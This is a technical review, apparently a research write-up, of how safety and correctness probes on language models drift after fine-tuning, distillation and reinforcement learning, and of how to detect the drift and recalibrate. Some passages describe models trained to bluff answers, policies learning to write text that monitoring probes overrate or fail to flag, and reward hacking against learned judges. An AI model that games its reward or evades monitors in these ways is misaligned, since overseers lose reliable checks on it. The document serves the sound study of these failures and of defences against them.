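| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

Instruction tuning rotated the direction by 17° to 34° and changed the frozen probe's AUROC by between −0.006 and +0.027. Across all eight successors, the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

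If the clouds were round, the frozen probe should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation d that a refitted probe achieved on the distilled models. It kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe does not use. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated those by similar amounts. The measurements are imprecise, though, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B the data are compatible with an AUROC loss of up to 0.045.

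One result suggests that calibration worsened, although the study did not measure it. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same probes assigned a probability of harm above 0.5 to 29–42% of requests on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. Their AUROC for telling these requests from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042. Distillation therefore seems to have raised the scores of harmless requests without much effect on the ranking.

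Shire and Kim (2026) measured the same kind of failure directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. After one update, a cutoff set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 15%, although no AUROC in their main set of tests changed by more than 0.006. According to Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues in *Feature Drift*, the features that a base model uses stay relevant after fine-tuning, but the patterns in which they become active change. This explanation would fit both results.

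A reused probe may rank examples less accurately on the successor model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning a small set of added parameters often had this effect on frozen safety probes, whereas storing the weights at lower precision mostly did not. The information they needed was usually still in the hidden states, but no longer along the direction the probes read.

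### Frozen probes after reinforcement learning

Tsatsos also looked at models that other researchers had trained from the same bases using only reinforcement learning. These models' hidden states had barely changed. Their average cosine similarity to the base model's hidden states on the same prompts was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because the changes were too small to test whether a probe still works after hidden states change.

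A longer run gave a different result. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports a coding run of 2,400 GRPO steps on a model from OLMo-3, a family of fully open language models. The prompts assign tasks to a list of entities, add distracting words, and then ask for one entity's task, which the probe has to identify. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe, which got worse at every checkpoint measured, and to 0.792 for the refitted one.

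It is unclear how much information the hidden states had lost. The model became worse at the same task, with accuracy on lists of ten entities falling from 59% to 51%, but a separate set of refitted probes showed no clear trend. The probe chooses among 25 tasks, so its accuracy can fall when some tasks' scores shift relative to others, even if each score still separates its own task from the rest. Its fall in accuracy from 86% to 71% therefore does not imply an equally large fall in AUROC.

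Refitted probes have done well after other kinds of post-training. The same study found that the accuracy of refitted probes on OLMo-2-7B rose from 78.7% for the base model to 95.3% after supervised fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes to OLMo-3 models and found lower error on each post-trained version than on the base model, regardless of the number of labels. A developer who can collect new labels will often find at least as much signal in the successor as in the base model.

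Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide the clearest case of scores changing while their ranking is preserved. In *Honesty Is a Race*, they gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles, each with a list of facts, a list of rules and a goal, and the model had to decide whether the goal follows. They deliberately rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, so the model could bluff. The answer "underivable" earned a reward only with a correct list of everything that does follow from the facts. On puzzles with proofs two levels deep, the base model's lists were correct 77% of the time, so the reward for a correct list had to be about 1.3 times the reward for a bluff to make the two answers equally rewarding on average. When the ratio was much lower, GRPO trained the model to answer "derivable" on nearly every puzzle.

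Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before this training to predict whether the goal is derivable. The frozen probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on the models that had learned to bluff. But the scores of underivable goals rose to between +2 and +13, past the cutoff that used to separate them from derivable ones. If the scores are read as log-odds, even +2 means a probability of 0.88 that the goal is derivable. Since the AUROC stayed high, the scores of derivable goals must have been mostly higher still.

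This probe detects a property of the puzzle rather than the correctness of an answer. For a model that always answers "derivable", the two are equivalent, because that answer is right exactly when the goal is derivable. The frozen probe could therefore rank such a model's answers by correctness almost perfectly while still assigning most of the wrong ones a high probability of being right.

### Why the results differ

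Part of the difference comes from how much the hidden states changed. They barely changed in the reinforcement learning models that Tsatsos examined, so any probe would have kept working. Distillation changed the hidden states much more. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study that tested frozen probes through the successive training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Even so, knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is not enough to predict whether a probe will keep working, because a short run on mathematics and 2,400 steps on code can have very different effects.

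Training can also shift a probe's scores by moving the hidden states along the probe's direction. The bluffing reward favoured one verdict on every puzzle, and the probe predicted whether that verdict was true. The probe's direction may well have overlapped with the model's tendency to give that verdict, in which case the training would have raised all the scores together. A correctness probe's scores could shift in a similar way if they partly reflect how certain the model is and post-training makes the model more certain of all its answers, right and wrong.

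The studies also used different metrics. AUROC, used by Tsatsos and for the bluffing models, cannot detect a shift in the scores. Accuracy, used for the OLMo-3 coding run, can fall because of a shift, a rotation or a loss of information.

A probe's AUROC can fall even when nobody trains the model against the probe. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation FAR.AI in which ordinary reinforcement learning on code left deception probes ranking worse than chance on non-coding tasks.

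### Probes that predict a model's errors

*Rankings survive, scales drift* (2026), an anonymous ICLR submission, comes closest to testing a correctness probe before and after post-training. Its probes use a vision-language model's hidden states to predict its errors. According to Shire and Kim's summary, post-training mostly moved all of a probe's scores by a similar amount, which preserved their ranking but left the probabilities miscalibrated. When the shift was common to all inputs, re-centring the scores using unlabelled inputs corrected it.

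The same study proved that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can calibrate the probe after every possible update. For example, suppose the log-odds of every answer rise by 1, so an answer that used to score 0.50 now scores 0.73. In one successor, the hidden states have shifted but the policy is no better than before, so these answers are still right 50% of the time. In another, the policy has improved and the hidden states reflect this, so these answers are right 73% of the time. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds would restore calibration on the first successor but break it on the second. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so a developer needs labels to tell which successor they have.

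A common shift may also be too simple to describe what happens elsewhere. The scores from Shire and Kim's harm probes changed in spread as well as in average, and it took both changes to explain how many harmless prompts crossed the cutoff.

Success probes behave similarly when only the inputs change. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's success on English problems, then applied them to problems in other languages. The probes still ranked problems usefully, but their Brier scores and ECE were much worse than those of probes trained with labels in the target language. The same score corresponded to a different success rate in each language, so no single correction would have worked for all of them.

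### Passing the successor's text through a frozen copy

A developer can keep a frozen copy of the base model and apply the probe to the copy's hidden states instead of the successor's. The successor writes an answer, and the copy processes that text without generating any of its own. The same text then always gets the same score, even if the successor's hidden states have shifted, shrunk or rotated.

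*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used this design to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes found factual claims in the model's text and estimated whether each was false. The policy could then retract or correct a suspect claim, and a second pair of probes estimated whether the retraction or correction solved the problem. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided the labels for training the probes. During reinforcement learning, the reward probes read the hidden states of the frozen base model, and their estimates formed part of the reward.

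The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it accounted for 35, and the corrections themselves for 13. These figures include using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections. For that step, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on the trained policy, which they argue is possible because the policy started from the base model's weights. A shift common to all the scores would not affect the choice, which depends only on how the scores rank.

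Two later projects used the frozen copy to probe for other properties. *Drop the Act* (2026) trained a probe to detect performative reasoning, steps written for show that do not contribute to the answer. On held-out text from the base model, its AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.991. During the policy's training, the frozen copy processed each of the policy's solutions and the probe scored every step. *Drop the Act* also measures success partly by the share of steps that the same frozen probe flags. On its own, a fall in that share could mean that the policy reasons more honestly or that it has learned to write in ways the probe does not detect.

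In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write new maths and programming tasks of suitable difficulty. For maths and code puzzles, their probe estimates whether a second model, the solver, would solve a task in one to three of eight attempts. Because the probe reads the frozen copy's hidden states, the task writer cannot earn a higher reward by shifting its own. When a 3-billion-parameter solver attempted the code puzzles, the share in the target range had risen from 10.1% to 20.0%. But the tasks also collapsed towards a single topic, because the task writer could still change its text and found a kind that the probe scored highly. Using the lowest score from several probes as the reward reduced the collapse.

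Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model in effect makes it a predictor whose only input is text. When it scores finished answers, it is an outcome reward model, so its calibration can still worsen if the mix of answers changes or if answers are selected by their scores.

The frozen copy also lacks anything the successor learned in post-training. If distillation taught the successor a theorem that the base model never learned, the copy's hidden states may not reflect that a proof using it is correct, and the probe may score the proof too low. The problem is worse for a probe at the end of the question, because its score for a given question on a frozen copy never changes, however much the policy improves. A probe on the successor's own hidden states might register the improvement, but its score might not rise by the right amount.

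| | Probe on the successor's hidden states | Probe on a frozen copy of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Can identical text get a different score after post-training? | Yes | No |
| Can training on the score change the hidden states that the probe reads without changing the text? | Yes | No |
| Can a change in what the policy writes spoil calibration? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the score reflect what the successor has learned? | Possibly | Only as far as the text shows it |
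| Extra cost for each answer | Very small | One pass of the base model over the text, plus memory for a second model |

Running the probe on the successor's hidden states and the frozen copy's for the same answers separates the two sources of error. Suppose a probe was calibrated on the base model, and the successor is right on 60% of a new set of answers. The probe's average score is 0.78 on the successor's hidden states and 0.65 on the frozen copy's. The text is the same, so the 13-point difference comes from the change in hidden states and can be measured without labels. The remaining 5 points come from the change in what the successor writes, and measuring them requires labels. If most of the error comes from the hidden states, switching to the frozen copy removes that part. If most of it comes from the text, the developer has to recalibrate or retrain the probe on the successor's answers.

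## Noticing the shift without new labels

A developer can compare a probe's scores on two models' hidden states without labels, and can run several other label-free checks at every checkpoint. They all compare the mean, spread or shape of the score distribution before and after post-training. The scores may come from stored questions and answers from before the change, or from the successor's new answers. A change in the scores isn't proof of damage, because a better policy should get higher scores.

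### False alarms at a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim measured how much ordinary model updates move a harm probe's scores on stored prompts. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the updated model. They tested 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of those updates again on a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in total.

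The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which mostly paired base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Of the other nine tests, eight started from an already post-trained model. The rate at least doubled in two of these nine and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference. The largest rise, mentioned earlier, was from 1.01% to 15.12%, between Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

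The only large fall in the probe's false-alarm rate came between two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct, when it dropped to about a twentieth of its old level. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, but AUROC only went from 0.978 to 0.973. Four later post-training steps in the OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 model families changed the false-alarm rate by at most 22%.

For a correctness probe, the equivalent of a false alarm is a wrong answer that scores above the acceptance cut-off. In the Mistral-7B test where false alarms rose most, the share of harmful prompts flagged also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%. If a correctness probe's acceptance rates for wrong and right answers changed by the same amounts, the accuracy of accepted answers would fall from 96% to 78% for a policy that is right 40% of the time.

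### The two-moment check

Shire and Kim's check estimates the new false-alarm rate from two numbers, the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores on stored harmless prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, the share at or above a threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − m) / s).

The developer calculates this share twice, once with the old model's m and s and once with the updated model's. The check gives a warning if the share has at least doubled or has fallen by at least half.

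Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. After an update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.525 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags an estimated 6.4% of harmless prompts. The higher mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%. AUROC would not change if the scores of harmful prompts moved in the same way.

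In the second group of updates, the mean and spread of the scores both mattered. Shire and Kim examined 63 combinations of update and layer, and the false-alarm rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 22 of them. Adjusting the old scores for the new mean and spread reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 77% of those 22 cases, while adjusting for the mean alone did so in 41%.

They compared the check with three alternatives on 156 combinations of update, prompt set and layer from the first group. One alternative counts the stored harmless prompts above the threshold. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the old and new score distributions to detect any difference between them. The AUROC rule, built from criteria in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, gives a warning if AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or is now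 below 0.70. In the table, an update is damaging if the false-alarm rate on separate harmless prompts at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaging updates flagged | Other updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-moment check | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Count above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises so many false alarms because it responds to changes too small to matter. With 1,000 scores before and 1,000 after, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is significant at the usual 5% level, but it would raise a 1% false-alarm rate only to about 1.5%. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold is about as accurate as the two-moment check and does not assume a bell curve. But only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts lie above a 1% threshold, so the count is noisy if the stored set is much smaller.

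About two thirds of these 156 cases were damaging, so warnings look more reliable here than they would if damage were rare. If only one update in ten were damaging, half of the two-moment check's warnings and 81% of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's would be false.

Comparing hidden states directly did not reliably reveal the shift. A standard measure of similarity between the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-alarm rate roughly tripled from the first model to the second.

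### From harm probes to correctness predictors

These figures all come from harm probes, and the equivalent figures for correctness predictors are unknown. Shire and Kim's method works only if the update can change a stored input's score and the input's old label is still right. A harmless prompt is harmless for any model, but the success rate on a question or an unfinished solution depends on the policy.

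Only a probe that scores finished answers is sure to meet both conditions. The developer can pass the base model's wrong answers through the successor and count how many now score above the cut-off. This measures how the changed hidden states affect the scores of old answers, but the successor's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

A frozen predictor that reads only text gives a stored input the same score after post-training as before, so its developer has to look at new answers to detect a shift, without knowing how many of them are right. Suppose a predictor accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and post-training raises the base rate of right answers from 0.44 to 0.71. The share of answers it accepts rises from 51% to 70%, although it still accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates. A warning based on this share would be a false alarm if the developer only wanted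 to know whether the predictor had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The shape of the score distribution can matter as well as its mean and spread. If half of a policy's answers score 0.4 and half score 0.8, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Scores spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.95 have almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation, but 7% of them pass a cut-off of 0.9, compared with none of the first set. The developer should therefore compare histograms too.

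Scoring both new and stored answers narrows down the cause, much as running a probe on a frozen copy does. If a probe's average score rises on new answers but not on stored ones, a general shift in the hidden states is unlikely. The policy may have improved, or it may be producing more answers of a kind that the probe overrates, and labels are needed to tell which.

### Why no label-free correction works for every update

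*Rankings survive, scales drift* proved for error probes that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can suit every successor, and the same limit applies to any correctness predictor. Suppose a predictor gives half of the answers 0.8 and the other half 0.4 for each of two successors. In the first, these answers are right 80% and 40% of the time, so the predictor is calibrated. In the second, they are right 60% and 20% of the time, so every score is 20 points too high. Because the scores are identical, any correction based on them alone must be the same for both successors. The best compromise is to change the scores to 0.7 and 0.3, which are 10 points off for both.

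*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows more generally that nobody can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about what changed.

The estimate of the successor's accuracy can depend heavily on which assumption is used. Suppose 40% of the base model's answers score 0.8, the rest score 0.4, and both scores are calibrated. On the successor, 50% of answers score 0.8 and the rest score 0.4. If each score keeps its old accuracy, the successor is right 60% of the time. If instead the right answers and the wrong answers each keep their old distribution of scores, as the base-rate formula assumes, it is right 82% of the time. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled scores exactly, so those scores can't be used to choose between them.

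According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), methods that monitor a deployed model without any labels need assumptions about the model's calibration to guarantee a false-alarm rate. For a correctness predictor, calibration is what the developer needs to test. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. If the first model is a correctness predictor, the second could go out of date for the same reasons.

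*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how large an uncorrected error can be. Its probe reads a video-language model's hidden states to judge whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer. On an outside benchmark, the frozen probe had an ECE of 0.81. Its accuracy was 14% at its old threshold and 87% at a threshold chosen for that benchmark. One label-free correction would estimate the new base rate from the share of cases above the threshold, but that share was wrong because the old threshold no longer worked. These figures do not measure the effect of post-training, because only the data had changed, not the model.

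A correction without new labels can work if the old labels remain valid. Shire and Kim reset each threshold using the stored harmless prompts, and in the first nine tests the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target. Mapping the new hidden states back onto the old ones was less reliable. It repaired the ranking of all 111 stale probes tested in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, but in Shire and Kim's tests, one version left the false-alarm rate wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13.

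### Distance from the base model

During training, a developer can also track how far the policy has moved from the base model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average of

log [π_new(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

over answers y that the new policy writes. Calculating it takes only the two models' token probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a penalty on this distance as the most popular way, as of 2026, to stop a policy from changing too much, so many developers already record it.

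Gao, Schulman and Hilton provided evidence in 2023 that KL divergence can serve as a warning. They trained policies on a learned reward while a fixed second model stood in for human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the second model's reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. But the turning point depends on the predictor and on how the policy changes, so no single KL value is safe in every case.

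A rare error shows why. Take the earlier example of a layout that earns 0.95 although the answer is always wrong. Raising its share from one answer in a thousand to 30%, with everything else in proportion, adds 28.5 points of overestimation. The KL divergence is only

0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.001) + 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.999) = 1.46.

A harmless change of wording with an average KL divergence of 0.01 per token gives a total of 5 over a 500-token answer. A threshold of 3 would therefore trigger a warning for the harmless change but not for the harmful one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about policies that learn to exploit a rare feature such as a flattering tone.

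The chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to such cases because it squares the ratio of probabilities. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses it to bound a reward model's average error on a new policy by

√((1 + χ²) × ε²),

where ε² is the mean squared error on the base model's answers, and 1 + χ² is the average over those answers of (π_new / π_base)². In the layout example, 1 + χ² is about 90. If the predictor makes no other errors, the bound is 0.286, almost exactly the true 0.285. But with a more typical Brier score of 0.17, the bound is 3.9, which is useless for a probability. The divergence is also hard to estimate, because a few rare answers contribute most of it and the developer may not have sampled any of them.

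Keeping the KL divergence low with a penalty doesn't guarantee that the reward stays accurate either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no better than the base model. This can't happen when the reward is a correctness probability, because its error is never more than 1, but log-odds have no such limit. The reward models they tested did not appear to have such extreme errors.

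### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another warning sign is growing disagreement among predictors trained for the same task. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. On familiar data, the models were almost equally accurate. When reinforcement learning then trained a summarisation policy on one model's scores, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries increasingly diverged. The rankings differed most between models from different pretraining runs and when the KL penalty was weak.

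Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each predictor's error as c + u, where c is common to all J predictors and u is specific to one. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J,

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores for one answer. The table applies this to two invented ensembles of five predictors.

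| Standard deviation of shared error | Standard deviation of individual error | Average disagreement | Standard deviation of the average score's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.10 |

The second ensemble's members disagree 16 times as much, but their average score is about twice as accurate. Afrin and Shihab also proved that no calculation from the scores alone can detect the error that all the predictors share. For example, five predictors could all give an answer type 0.9 whether its true accuracy was 0.9 or 0.5.

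Shared errors are common. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four judges reduced the error variance only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. They measured those errors against another learned judge, whose own noise looks like error shared by all four, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 1.5. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained on ensembles still learned to overuse formulaic answers, because every member overrated them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to school maths problems, and late in training their combined reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell.

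Predictors built on different pretrained models are likely to share fewer errors than predictors fine-tuned from the same model, but they can still share errors about answers that were rare in training data the models had in common.

### When to collect labels

Because these checks can miss serious errors, a warning is a reason to label sooner, but the absence of one is not a reason to skip labelling. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends re-testing probes after any fine-tuning by default. A reasonable rule for correctness predictors is:

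1. After each completed round of fine-tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning, label a sample of the successor's answers before relying on the probabilities, even if every check looks normal.
2. During a round, label early if the share of stored wrong answers that a probe accepts has doubled or halved, if the KL divergence has doubled since the last labelled checkpoint, or if ensemble disagreement or the scores on new answers fall outside their normal range.
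3. If nothing triggers a warning during a long round, label at fixed intervals anyway, because a shared error may not affect any of the checks.

To find the normal range, the developer can draw repeated batches of answers from the last labelled checkpoint, using the same questions and batch size as in the later checks. The doubling rule for KL divergence is a rule of thumb, and the developer can raise the threshold if harmless changes trigger it too often.

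Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If one check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) offers tests of accuracy and calibration that control the false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period, but they need some labels. A developer without labels has to decide whether a warning justifies the cost of collecting them. If half of the warnings are real, collecting labels after each one pays off when an undetected failure would cost more than twice as much as the labels.

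About 400 labels are enough for a first response. With that many, a test at the 5% level would detect a true average gap of 6 points between score and accuracy about 85% of the time.

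## Recalibrating with a small labelled sample

A developer can often repair a predictor by recalibrating it on a few hundred labelled answers from the successor, without retraining it. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of how many labels they need, starting with the fewest. Here s is the predictor's score, logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)) is its log-odds, and σ is the logistic function.

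| Method | Corrected probability | Error it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | σ(logit(s) + logit(b₂) − logit(b₁)) | All odds are too high or too low by the same factor |
| New threshold | None: accept the answer if s ≥ τ | The accepted answers contain too many errors, or too few answers pass |
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(s) / T) | Scores are too extreme or too close to 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | σ(a × logit(s) + b) | Both of the errors in the odds: a wrong factor and a wrong scale |
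| Isotonic regression | The best-fitting step function that never decreases | Any error that leaves higher scores more reliable than lower ones |

### What each method can fix

The base-rate correction needs one new number, the successor's accuracy b₂. With n labels, the standard error of the resulting shift in log-odds is about 1 / √(n × b₂ × (1 − b₂)). For 100 labels, that is 0.20 if half the answers are right and 0.27 if 17% are. At 17%, the true factor for the odds could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.7 times the estimate. Questions this hard require about 1.8 times as many labels for the same precision as questions with 50% accuracy.

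A developer who only accepts or rejects answers can skip the probabilities and look for the lowest threshold at which few enough accepted answers are wrong. With few labels, a bad threshold can look good by luck. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, guards against this with the Clopper-Pearson bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the number of errors observed. If none of n accepted answers is wrong, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Showing that the error rate is below 10% therefore takes 29 accepted answers with no errors, or 57 if the developer picks the best of 20 thresholds. Shen applied the method to the stated confidence of eleven small models on two sets of questions, with 200 labels per set. The method found a threshold that kept errors below 20% for only three of the 22 combinations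 of model and question set, and none that kept them below 10%.

Temperature scaling pulls scores towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and pushes them away if T is below 1. A score of exactly 0.5 never moves, and no other score can cross it. Shen proved that if every score is above 0.5 while accuracy is below 0.5, the ECE stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy for every T. For one model with 22.4% accuracy on one set, the best temperature left the ECE at 0.283, just above the lower bound of 0.276, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

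Platt scaling with a = 1 shifts the log-odds, as the base-rate correction does, and with b = 0 it is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. It therefore suits a probe whose log-odds have shifted or shrunk. Agnihotri and Kapoor obtained a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 for their judge, which is almost a pure shift and turns a score of 0.80 into 0.71. Both a and b need to be fitted to labelled data. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed a = √3 from earlier research to language models' forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

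Isotonic regression starts from the observed accuracy at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever the lower one has the higher accuracy. If seven of ten answers scored 0.6 are right but only five of ten answers scored 0.7 are, both scores become 0.6. The method can fit curves that Platt scaling cannot, but it also fits noise in the sample.

Two comparisons support Platt scaling as the default. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found it consistently competitive, whereas temperature scaling raised ECE by up to 0.19 in some settings. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combined verdicts from several language-model judges, found Platt scaling the most robust choice. Isotonic regression overfitted when the combined scores took only a few distinct values.

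### A worked example

Suppose a predictor gives only the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and was calibrated on the base model, which was right 55% of the time. The developer asks the successor 200 questions and labels one answer to each as correct or incorrect. They use 100 of the labelled answers to fit each method and the other 100 to test it.

| Score | Right, fitting half | Base-rate correction | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Right, test half |
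|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 of 30 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2 of 30 |
| 0.50 | 10 of 40 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 40 |
| 0.80 | 18 of 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 16 of 30 |

Accuracy in the fitting half is 0.31, so the base-rate correction multiplies all odds by (0.31 / 0.69) / (0.55 / 0.45) = 0.37.

For Platt scaling, a standard logistic regression finds the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. The fitted probabilities then add up to 31, the observed number of right answers, and their sum over answers scored 0.8 exceeds their sum over answers scored 0.2 by 15, the observed difference in right answers. This gives a = 0.97 and b = −1.00. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so its new probability is σ(−1.00) = 0.27.

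Temperature scaling can meet only the second condition. The best T is 1.26, which leaves the average score at 0.50.

| Measured on the test half | Average score minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | +0.20 | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| Base-rate correction | +0.01 | 0.036 | 0.179 |
| Temperature | +0.20 | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| Platt | +0.01 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| Isotonic | +0.01 | 0.050 | 0.180 |

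Even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.06 here by chance, so the test cannot distinguish between the three methods that worked, but it does show that they helped. The 95% interval for the average gap was 0.12 to 0.28 with the original scores and −0.07 to 0.09 after Platt scaling. Platt scaling also lowered the Brier score by 0.041, with an interval of 0.006 to 0.077.

The individual probabilities are less certain than the average. For a score of 0.5, the fitted probability is 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.38.

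Splitting the labels in half wastes some of them. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, recommend cross-fitting instead. The developer divides the answers into five parts, fits on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been tested once. Every answer gets a probability from a fit that did not include it, and the final fit can then use all the labels.

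### Recalibrate or refit?

The AUROC in the example is 0.73 on the test half before and after each correction, because none of the corrections changes the order of the scores. Shen proved that a strictly increasing map also leaves the possible sets of accepted answers unchanged, so it cannot make an acceptance rule more accurate at a given acceptance rate. Isotonic regression can turn different scores into ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two scores. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3, leaving fewer thresholds to choose from.

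The AUROC on the successor's answers therefore shows whether recalibration can be enough. The developer should compare it with the AUROC on the base model's answers to the same questions.

| AUROC on the successor | What to do |
|---|---|
| About the same as on the base model, and high enough for the task | Recalibrate |
| Lower by 0.05 or more, and the 95% interval for the drop excludes zero | Refit or retrain the predictor, then recalibrate it |
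| Apparently lower, but the interval includes zero | Recalibrate for now and collect more labels |
| About the same, but too low for the task | Look for a better predictor |

The 0.05 is a rule of thumb. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a smaller drop would be hard to confirm. Whether the AUROC is high enough depends on the use. In the worked example, only 34 of the 60 highest-scoring answers were right, so no recalibration could give an acceptance rule with 90% accuracy.

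Retraining a predictor that still ranks well may improve it only slightly. Agnihotri and Kapoor retrained the classifier on top of their judge with 1,600 labelled answers from other models, and its Brier score was 0.178, compared with 0.179 for Platt scaling alone. On RewardBench 2, which tests preferences between answers rather than correctness, retraining with 400 labels lowered the score from 0.212 to 0.185. The judge had not been trained on preferences before, so it had more to learn.

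### How far 100 labels go

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested recalibration with 100 labels from a new domain. With the two Platt parameters fitted on maths, their judge's ECE on code was 0.142. Refitting the parameters on 100 labelled code answers lowered it to 0.090 on average, and helped in 19 of 20 random splits of the data. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.075. Each test used about 500 answers, and at that size even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, so some real error probably remained in both domains.

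Khan and Misri varied the number of labels used to recalibrate Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options and gives each a probability. They grouped the questions by type and number of options, and fitted each group separately. Platt scaling needed 20 labels per group to cut the average ECE by more than 35%, and isotonic regression needed 80. Isotonic regression's ECE was zero on the answers used to fit it but 0.108 under cross-fitting, which is why held-out testing matters. Temperature scaling did so with 10 labels, but it used the probabilities of all the options, which a predictor with a single score does not have. All the questions were synthetic and labelled by a language model, so recalibrating on real data may take more labels.

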